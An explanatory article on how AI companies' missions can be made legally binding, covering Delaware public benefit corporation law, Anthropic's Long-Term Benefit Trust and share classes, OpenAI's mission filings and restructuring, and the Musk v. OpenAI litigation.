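# Binding an AI Company to Its Mission: Corporate Charters, Contracts with Charities, and Regulators

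## What makes a company's mission legally binding

The leading AI companies all word their missions in terms of humanity, and *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of them. Google DeepMind's mission, stated on a web page, is to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" in the OpenAI Charter, which despite its name is only a public statement of principles. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, undertakes to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in the certificate of incorporation that it filed with the state of Delaware. That certificate is a legal instrument, but the people who control a company can usually amend its certificate.

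### How OpenAI and Anthropic reworded their missions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Like most American charities, it briefly describes its mission in an annual return to the federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in November 2024, gave the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, omitted "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, OpenAI means autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically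 valuable work.

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission statement. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, he interprets the change as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The history of the wording makes that less clear. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the programmer Willison (2026), compares the wording in OpenAI's annual returns for 2016 to 2024. The 2016 version included helping the world "build safe AI technology" and sharing plans openly. OpenAI cut the part about sharing in 2018 and added "safely" only in 2022. The word therefore appeared in just two annual returns, though the mission had mentioned "safe AI" from the start.

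More importantly, a tax form is separate from a corporate charter. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes its original certificate of incorporation from December 2015. The certificate gave OpenAI's purpose as to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI later amended the certificate, and the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui, writing before the restructuring of October 2025, quotes the new purpose as to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The same words appeared on the tax form some months later. The amended certificate does contain the word "safely", but in a sentence about work that the charity "may also" support. The only change to its governing documents that OpenAI reported with the 2024 return was its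 new name.

OpenAI seems to have brought its tax form into line with its certificate. As Willison points out, the IRS can use the form to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption, but deleting "safely" from it did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. Ebrahim's second argument is stronger, that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission does not mention it. But the certificate's main clause already omitted safety while the tax form still included "safely".

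Anthropic changed the certificate itself. Willison (2026) quotes both versions, from copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates replace the second phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) quoted the new wording in October 2023, so the change had been made by then. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, keeps the wording in substance. This change matters more in law than OpenAI's, though Willison found OpenAI's history much more interesting, because Anthropic rewrote the sentence that its directors have to take into account. The rewrite may not have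 altered anything in practice, since it is hard to think of a decision that would be proper under one version and improper under the other.

### A mission in the corporate charter

Many company missions have no legal force. Google included "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the phrase was not legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The three main places to make a mission binding are the corporate charter, a contract, and the purposes of a charity supervised by a state attorney general.

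The corporate charter, or certificate of incorporation, brings a company into existence and sets its purpose and the rights of its shares. The founders write it. In Delaware, the board of directors proposes amendments, and stockholders with a majority of the votes must approve them, unless the charter requires a larger majority. Customers, employees and the public have no say in writing or amending the charter.

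Directors run the company, and they owe it and its stockholders fiduciary duties of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own, and care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. The usual powers for holding directors accountable all belong to stockholders. As Hwang and Lund explain in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, stockholders can elect directors, put forward proposals and inspect the books.

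In an ordinary company, directors' fiduciary duty can conflict with a mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. According to Gadinis, refusing the offer would therefore have breached the directors' duty, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

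A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. In a case like Twitter's, a PBC's directors could give weight to the public forum. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the effect as "legal latitude" for its board, which seems accurate because the directors must consider the mission but can decide how much weight to give it.

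If directors neglect the mission in a public benefit corporation's charter, only stockholders with a minimum stake have standing, which is the right to bring that claim before a court. Judges generally defer to directors who had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. This rule is sensible for business decisions, where judges have no special skill, but it makes a broad mission very hard to enforce.

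### A mission in a contract

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce and that neither side can amend alone. This makes it attractive to anyone who distrusts a company's future owners, because a new board can rewrite the charter with the stockholders' votes but needs the other side's consent to rewrite a contract.

To be legally binding, a promise generally needs terms definite enough for a judge to tell whether the parties kept them. It also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. If a company announces that it will give a tenth of its profits to a charity and then doesn't, the charity ordinarily cannot sue unless it paid for the promise or took on work in exchange. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration because somebody reasonably relied on it and lost out, and American courts have often favored charities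 trying to collect unpaid pledges. English law also enforces a one-sided promise if it is made in a deed, a formal document with its own signing rules.

The parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and so can a third-party beneficiary, someone who did not sign but whom the parties meant to benefit. Courts do not extend this right to people who merely happen to gain from the contract. A contract "for the benefit of humanity" would on its face benefit eight billion people, and it is hard to imagine a court letting each of them sue. A charity can instead sign the contract as a party, which gives it standing to sue in its own name even if it owns no shares.

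What it could win is less certain. The normal remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum of money that puts the claimant where it would have been had the other side performed. This works well for late deliveries of steel. If an AI company breaks a promise by releasing a dangerous model too early, however, the charity may not have lost a penny, and the court may award it a token amount. There are two ways to deal with this:

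- The parties can agree on liquidated damages, a sum that they fix in the contract as the price of a breach. Courts will refuse to enforce the clause if the sum is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.
- The charity can ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the company promised. (An order to refrain from something is an injunction.) Courts grant these orders when money would be an inadequate substitute. They are reluctant to do so when the promise is vague or when a judge would have to supervise the company's work for years, so "do not release the model before the test is finished" is a much better candidate than "develop AI responsibly".

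A contract also has a weakness that a charter lacks, because the counterparty can agree to end or weaken the promise made to it. Lawyers call this a release. The company's stockholders cannot cancel the contract by a vote, but the charity's directors can sign a release, perhaps in return for money. Whether the promise lasts therefore depends largely on who controls the charity, rather than on who controls the company.

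### A mission as the purpose of a charity

The law limits what a charity's directors can sign away. The founders write the charity's purpose into its founding document, and its property is then held for that purpose. A charity has no stockholders to watch over the directors. Some charities have members, but OpenAI's members are its directors. Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in California, directors become members when they join the board and stop being members when they leave. The members vote on amendments to the certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's founding document. By the end of 2024 the board had nine voting directors, so on paper the same nine people could propose a new purpose and approve it.

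The main check on a charity's power to change its mission comes from the courts and the state attorney general. OpenAI's 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its purposes. According to Chan Loui, a charity bound by this kind of dedication needs a court's authorization to change its overall purpose, at least for assets it already holds for the old purpose, and the attorney general is a necessary party to the case. The court applies a doctrine called *cy pres* (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"), which allows a change only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The assets must then go to a purpose reasonably close to the original.

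Changing a charity's purpose is legally difficult, but directors can argue that they are not changing it. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the for-profit company and left the charity with a minority stake and money for grants in health care, education and science. The company's position, as Chan Loui reads it, was that this changed only the charity's activities, since making grants also benefits humanity. Chan Loui thinks that argument would be plausible for a charity with a general purpose but not for this one, whose main activity was to oversee the development of AGI. OpenAI also could not call the purpose impracticable because investors would not fund the company under the charity's control, since the purpose was never to build AGI first.

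It is mainly the state attorney general who can take such an argument to court, though fellow directors sometimes can too. Members of the public generally cannot, and have to persuade the attorney general to act. In January 2024, for example, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California's attorney general urging an investigation into whether to seek OpenAI's dissolution. An attorney general can decline such a request, or settle on terms that the people who made it dislike.

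Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, published *An Open Letter* in 2025 and argued in a later letter that the attorneys general can police the board of OpenAI's charity but not the board of the company beneath it. If that is right, they can hold the company to the mission only as far as the charity has power over the company. The attorneys general eventually allowed a revised plan on conditions, which appear in a memorandum between California and OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025) and alongside Delaware's statement of no objection in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). According to Not For Private Gain, one condition put the charity's mission into the for-profit company's certificate as well.

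### Four questions to ask of any mission

Four questions bring out the differences between these arrangements:

1. Who can change the mission?
2. Who can sue if the company ignores it?
3. What can a court order?
4. Does the promise survive a sale of the company, or a change in the counterparty?

The fourth depends partly on the kind of sale. A buyer of all the shares gets the company with its contracts still in force, and in a merger the surviving company takes on the obligations of the one that disappears. But a buyer who takes only the assets (the models, the chips, the staff) generally doesn't take on the seller's promises, unless the contract guards against this. The counterparty may also dissolve, run out of money for lawyers, or gain directors who are friendly to the company.

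Alder AI is a hypothetical Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose charter states its public benefit as "benefit humanity". Three founders hold 60% of the votes and a venture fund holds the rest. Alder's safety team advises against releasing a new model. The board releases it anyway because a competitor is about to launch something similar.

The founders can change the mission because they elect the board and have enough votes to approve an amendment. The fund could sue, but it stands to make money from the release. Neither the safety team nor the public can sue over the mission, although someone injured by the model might have an ordinary claim for that injury. If the fund did sue, the judge would ask whether the directors had honestly considered the public benefit, and a short memo on how the model will help doctors and schoolchildren would probably be enough. Anyone who buys all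 the company's shares can also remove "benefit humanity" immediately after the sale.

If Alder had also made the same promise to an independent charity, which paid for it, the founders could no longer drop it by themselves, and the charity would have standing to sue. But a judge would still have trouble enforcing it, because an order to "benefit humanity" doesn't specify what Alder must do, and the court might well find the words too vague to form a contract. The charity would have done better to bargain for a narrower promise, such as not releasing any model until an outside laboratory has tested it. A judge can check whether the testing has happened and can order Alder to wait. Someone who bought Alder's shares would get a company still bound by this promise, and would then have every reason to offer the charity a large donation to release Alder from it.

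## Anthropic: a mission in the corporate charter, guarded by a trust

On its own, the purpose clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation would be about as secure as the one in Alder AI's charter. So in 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who now elect a majority of the company's board. In November 2026 the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange and gave its founders a special share that carries most of the ordinary votes. The mission now depends on the trustees, the founders, and a Delaware statute that gives everyone else very little say.

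### What the Delaware statute requires

Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* set the special rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Almost anything qualifies, since a public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

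Section 365 requires directors to balance the named benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. It doesn't rank the three or set a minimum weight for any.

It also protects directors who get the balance wrong. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet. Suppose Anthropic's board releases a model against the advice of its safety staff. If the directors read the advice and discussed it, the decision was informed. The release may make their own shares much more valuable, but under the statute, owning stock doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest in such decisions unless it would in an ordinary company. And many people of sound judgment would approve of releasing a model that competitors are about to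 match.

A successful claimant might not get money from the directors either. Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. In a PBC, failing to balance the three interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. In a company with the usual exemption, the claimant would have to ask for an order that stops or reverses the decision.

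The public cannot sue under these rules. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If a PBC exists to provide clean water, the people who drink the water cannot sue its directors for neglecting that purpose.

Under Section 367, stockholders who want to sue must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group, when they bring the case. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so at the $88.91 closing price on November 20, 2026, a 2% holding would cost about $30 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, stockholders need only about 22,500 shares to sue.

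A charity could therefore gain standing to sue Anthropic over its mission by buying $2 million of its shares. It would generally need to own the shares before the decision it objects to, and it would still have to overcome the protection in section 365, which is harder. But the listing has greatly increased the number of people who can bring a case.

PBCs must also report to their stockholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted the benefit. They choose their own objectives and standards for the report and need not publish it unless their charter or bylaws require that.

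### The vote that removes the purpose

Delaware used to make a PBC's purpose harder to remove than an ordinary charter provision. Under section 363 in the 2017 edition of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or change its public benefit. Converting to a PBC was also difficult. When the Delaware General Assembly created PBCs, it gave stockholders who opposed a conversion appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court.

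The legislature repealed these rules in 2020. Section 363 now only prevents nonprofit corporations without stock from merging into PBCs. A company deletes a public benefit through the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, which requires a majority of the outstanding voting power unless the charter sets a higher threshold. A class of shares also votes separately if the amendment would harm that class's rights.

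This made it much easier for existing companies to become PBCs, and also easier for them to stop.

Elon Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in 2023 under Nevada's benefit corporation law, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on the company's impact. xAI ended its benefit status about a year later, in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on a CNBC report and the company's filings with Nevada's secretary of state. The press noticed only in the following year. The case offers little evidence of how a Delaware court would treat a mission, because the people who controlled xAI ended the obligation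 by filing a document, and nobody needed to go to court.

### Selling a public benefit corporation

In an ordinary Delaware company, a mission is most at risk from the stockholders when control is being sold. Under the *Revlon* decision of 1986, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Until last summer, no Delaware judge had ruled in writing on whether this duty applied to PBCs.

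The case that settled it, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, and two of its lenders offered $20 million in new financing and proposed to convert the company's debts to them into shares. The deal would raise their holding from around 25% to nearly 85% (*Delaware Chancery*, 2026). Other stockholders sued.

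On July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, ruled against the plaintiffs. It reasoned that directors cannot have a duty to get the best price when section 365 requires them to balance price against other interests, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). The court suggested that judges might examine such sales more closely than other PBC decisions, under a test it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". But Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* says the court never worked out what that test would involve, because the directors won under the ordinary protection in section 365. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs had accepted that the committee evaluating the deal was independent and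 disinterested. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again.

If a bidder like Musk in the Twitter case made a very high offer for a PBC, its directors could now refuse with a court decision to support them. The law firm Wachtell Lipton goes a little further in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), writing that directors "can and must" balance the interests in a sale. That states the duty correctly, but the ruling would also protect directors who thought carefully about the mission and then sold to a buyer who planned to abandon it. The ruling helps a board that wants to protect its mission from stockholders, but nobody can use it to force an unwilling board to do so.

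### Who votes at Anthropic

Since the statute leaves nearly everything to the board, the important question is who chooses the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
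| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

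(OpenAI also has Class N shares, but those carry its foundation's power to appoint directors, so the two are almost opposites.)

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the new founders' share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The seven founders together own around a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Their control of the vote does not depend on how much stock they keep or how much new stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once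 Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The board has seven seats. The Trust fills four, and the general vote fills three. The founders have the majority in the general vote, so in practice they choose those three directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Outside investors now have less influence over the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of voting preferred stock elected one director themselves before the listing, but the general vote now fills that seat.

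### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but going by Lichtenberg's descriptions, none of the four made a career in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. The lack of a safety specialist might not matter much in a dispute about honesty or conflicts of interest, but it could matter a lot if the trustees had to decide whether a board was being reckless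 with a model.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq usually requires this committee to be independent but exempts "controlled" companies, and the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is also a founder and chairs the board. Management therefore learns who the next trustee will be before the appointment, though the committee's right to notice does not include a veto.

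The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions, but that power appears to be indirect. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the Trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The purpose, loops presumes, was to let the Trust act through its directors.

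This only works if the directors' seats are filled. One of the Trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled his seat by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by the stockholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months the Trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, because the trustees had not used the one power they clearly have, which is to appoint directors.

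Few people can hold the trustees to account. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for neglecting their interests. Anthropic set up its Trust as a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. In the 2023 version, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described it, that right belonged to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of its stock for long enough. Neither is a very promising enforcer, because the trustees elect most of the board that would decide whether the company sues, and the trustees are supposed to be independent of the stockholders. Customers, charities and the general public had no right to enforce the Trust.

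### Who can overrule the Trust

In its 2023 account of the Trust, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it included them because the Trust was an experiment whose design might need correcting. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors, because Anthropic expected the stakes to grow and its own experience to reduce the need for corrections.

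The failsafe attracted suspicion early. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's earlier certificates from Delaware to follow up on a post titled "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reports finding little of importance beyond the voting thresholds.

By the autumn of 2026 the override no longer appeared in the charter. loops found that the certificate then in force allowed the Trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several classes. loops presumed that the agreement creating the Trust contained a separate way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve it. That agreement was not public in early October, and neither was a voting agreement that the Trust appears to be party to and that might restrict whom it can appoint.

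In 2023 a supermajority of stockholders would have included the outside investors, so the obvious danger was that investors who had put in billions would remove trustees who got in the way of their returns. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This would explain the employees' Class E stock, which according to Popular AI votes on "specified protections". If Mowshowitz is right, the listing means that investors can no longer remove trustees by themselves, and the danger now comes from inside the company.

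The size of that danger depends on what share of employees it takes to tip the balance, which Mowshowitz's summary does not give. The Trust is much weaker if 51% is enough than if it takes 90%. It also matters whether departing employees keep their votes, since people who resign over safety are the most likely to side with the trustees. Anyone judging the Trust needs those terms and the text of the trust agreement more than another description of the trustees' backgrounds.

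### Deleting the purpose clause, vote by vote

Suppose that in 2027 some of Anthropic's leaders want to delete the public benefit from the certificate and turn the company into an ordinary corporation. Under Delaware's default rules, they would have to do the following:

1. Win a board vote. With all seven seats filled, this takes four directors. If the three from the general vote are in favor, they need one of the Trust's four.
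2. Get past the trustees, who can remove a director they elected and appoint another. The trustees have to find out in time and agree among themselves.
3. Notify the stockholders. No vote happens here, but a listed company has to send out a public document explaining the proposal, so Anthropic could not do this as quietly as xAI did.
4. Win the general stockholder vote. The founders' single share supplies 50.1%, which is enough. Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. If no four agree, the share follows the public's split, and the public stockholders decide the matter.
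5. Win any separate class vote. Deleting the purpose would not alter the rights attached to the Trust's share or the employees' shares, so neither class would vote on it by default. They would do so only if Anthropic's charter gives them that right, for example by including the purpose clause among the employees' "specified protections".
6. File the amendment with Delaware's secretary of state.

Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and founders, so each counts in both groups. Under Delaware's default rules, the two of them, two more directors (one from the Trust's side) and two more founders could delete the purpose clause even if every public stockholder voted against it. Anthropic's charter may well require more, and a higher threshold or a separate class vote would raise the number of people needed above six.

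If all four of the Trust's directors refused, the founders would need to ask the employees to join them in overruling the Trust, replace the directors, and then start again at the first step. Anthropic has considered what would happen if somebody who doesn't share its mission obtained its Class T share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose. That offers some protection, but only until the new directors and the stockholders amend those provisions.

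The mission might be safer in one respect after the founders leave. Once their share has gone, the public's Class A shares decide the general vote, while the Trust's share does not expire. The board also splits into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer cannot replace all the directors at one meeting. Deleting the purpose would then require the agreement of a Trust-appointed director and a majority of the public stockholders, two parties with much less in common than a company's founders and its employees.

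### Whether the override is a good idea

A good argument for Anthropic's design is that investors knew about it when they bought, so they can hardly claim to be surprised if the company later delays a profitable model. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. Investors still bought the shares, which closed on November 20 above their $83 offer price. Zinner puts the company's proceeds from the offering and a concurrent private sale at about $117 billion.

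The Trust also has an advantage over a contract with a charity, because trustees who conclude that the directors are doing a bad job can replace them without having to point to a precise promise, prove a breach or get a remedy from a court. For a mission as vague as Anthropic's, this is probably the only kind of enforcement that could work.

However, disclosure protects the company from its investors, but not from others who might abandon the mission. The filing also disclosed that the founders have most of the general vote and, with the employees, can overrule the Trust, so anyone who paid extra because of the mission accepted those terms.

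This makes the override a serious weakness. The trustees would need their power only in a real dispute with management, such as one over replacing directors who insisted on releasing a dangerous model. The founders would be on management's side, and many employees would have a large part of their wealth in the company's stock. The precedent at OpenAI is discouraging. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Trustees who expect to lose an override vote will avoid the dispute, so the override can weaken them even if no one uses it.

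Anthropic still has a reason to want a way to remove the trustees. They choose their own successors, can stay indefinitely, and answer to almost nobody in court. If they became incompetent, or fell under the influence of a government or a competitor, a company without an override could not remove them. According to the S-1, planning for the loss of the Trust's share is meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", which restates the 2023 argument in milder terms.

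That argument was stronger in 2023, when the Trust was new and elected few directors. Anthropic itself expected the need for corrections to fall over time. It could also give the power to remove trustees for misconduct to a court or an outside charity, instead of to the people the trustees supervise. As it stands, the founders need the support of employees, who work for them, to overrule the Trust.

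## Musk v. OpenAI: a donor tries to enforce a founding promise

Anthropic's stockholders can sue over its mission, at least in theory, because they own part of the company. OpenAI began as a charity, so the donors who funded its early research owned no part of it. One of the largest was Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued to enforce a promise he said it had made him to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He had no signed agreement containing that promise. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's mission ended without a decision on whether the promise existed.

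### What Musk gave and what the founders told him

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). He paid $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. He paid nearly $10 million of the rent after leaving the board in February 2018.

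Musk relied partly on OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which included a clause about open sourcing technology "when applicable" and stated that the charity existed for nobody's private gain. The founders had also agreed in emails that the foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world.

The most specific assurances came in September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent a similar message through a board member. But in his private notes that November, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a "b-corp" three months later, "then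 it was a lie". Musk's own commitment to the nonprofit was weaker than his ultimatum suggests, since he also proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow".

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that would pay investors a capped return. The charity then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

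### How the contract claim disappeared

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then started again in federal court that August. His complaint of November 2024 made 26 claims, according to DT Next's *Elon Musk withdraws fraud claims in OpenAI case before trial*. The judge set the antitrust and other competition claims aside for a possible second phase. These were the main claims about the founding promise:

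| Claim | What Musk had to show | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implied contract | OpenAI had agreed to his terms through its conduct | Musk gave it up in October 2025 |
| Interference with contract (Microsoft) | Microsoft knowingly caused OpenAI to break a contract | The judge rejected it in January 2026 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI's leaders misled him, and he relied on what they said | Musk dropped both in April 2026 |
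| Breach of charitable trust | He gave for a specific charitable purpose, and OpenAI departed from it | Went to trial |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI unfairly kept a benefit it had received from him | Went to trial |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Microsoft knew of the breach and helped | Went to trial |

Musk gave up the contract claim because the judge ordered him to choose among his theories, and he chose unjust enrichment. As a result, no court ruled on whether the emails and the certificate formed a contract. The claim would have been hard to win. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, writing in ProMarket soon after the first lawsuit, doubted that the "founding agreement" was a real contract and pointed out that the board would decide when the condition "when applicable" was met. Dropping the contract claim also forced Musk to concede his claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early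 investor, had interfered with the contract.

Musk's fraud claims had lost most of their value by the time he dropped them. According to *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he was no longer asking for compensation for himself, and the judge had ruled that he could not get punitive damages without it.

### Why a donor could sue at all

Donors usually cannot sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. Once they have made a gift, the money belongs to the charity, and they have no more legal interest in it than a stranger does. Without this rule, a charity with ten thousand donors could also face ten thousand lawsuits about what its mission means. The law leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. Under the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential 1959 summary of American law, even the settlor, the person who creates a charitable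 trust, could not sue to enforce it.

California has gradually relaxed this rule. In *Holt* (1964), its supreme court held that both the attorney general and people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, could sue. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery on written conditions, and UCLA failed to hire a qualified person. An appeals court let the donor sue to enforce the conditions. The third edition of the Restatement then added settlors to the list of people who can sue.

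Gonzalez Rogers relied on these authorities to hold that Musk had standing. She applied California law, although OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because its assets and main activities were in California. OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money by donating through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which owns the money while the donor recommends where to send it. She rejected this argument too, because the funds had passed on the money as Musk advised.

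But Musk had standing only if his gifts had created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create one, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can. In an earlier ruling, reported by Fortune (2025), Gonzalez Rogers had indicated that the whole case would depend on this point. Musk testified that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI replied that he had simply donated to the organization. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

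### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Musk asked for as much as $134 billion, all of it for OpenAI's charity, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that the charity's remaining wealth was no defense, because a bank robber can't point to the money left in the vault. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's donations. She ridiculed the idea that gifts made years ago carried restrictions strong enough "to last forever".

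On May 18, after less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. It did not decide who was right about the conditions on his donations. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw's account of the verdict. Each period starts when the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to. Musk filed in August 2024, so to meet the deadlines he must have had no reason to know of the wrong before August 2021 for the first claim, or August 2022 for the second.

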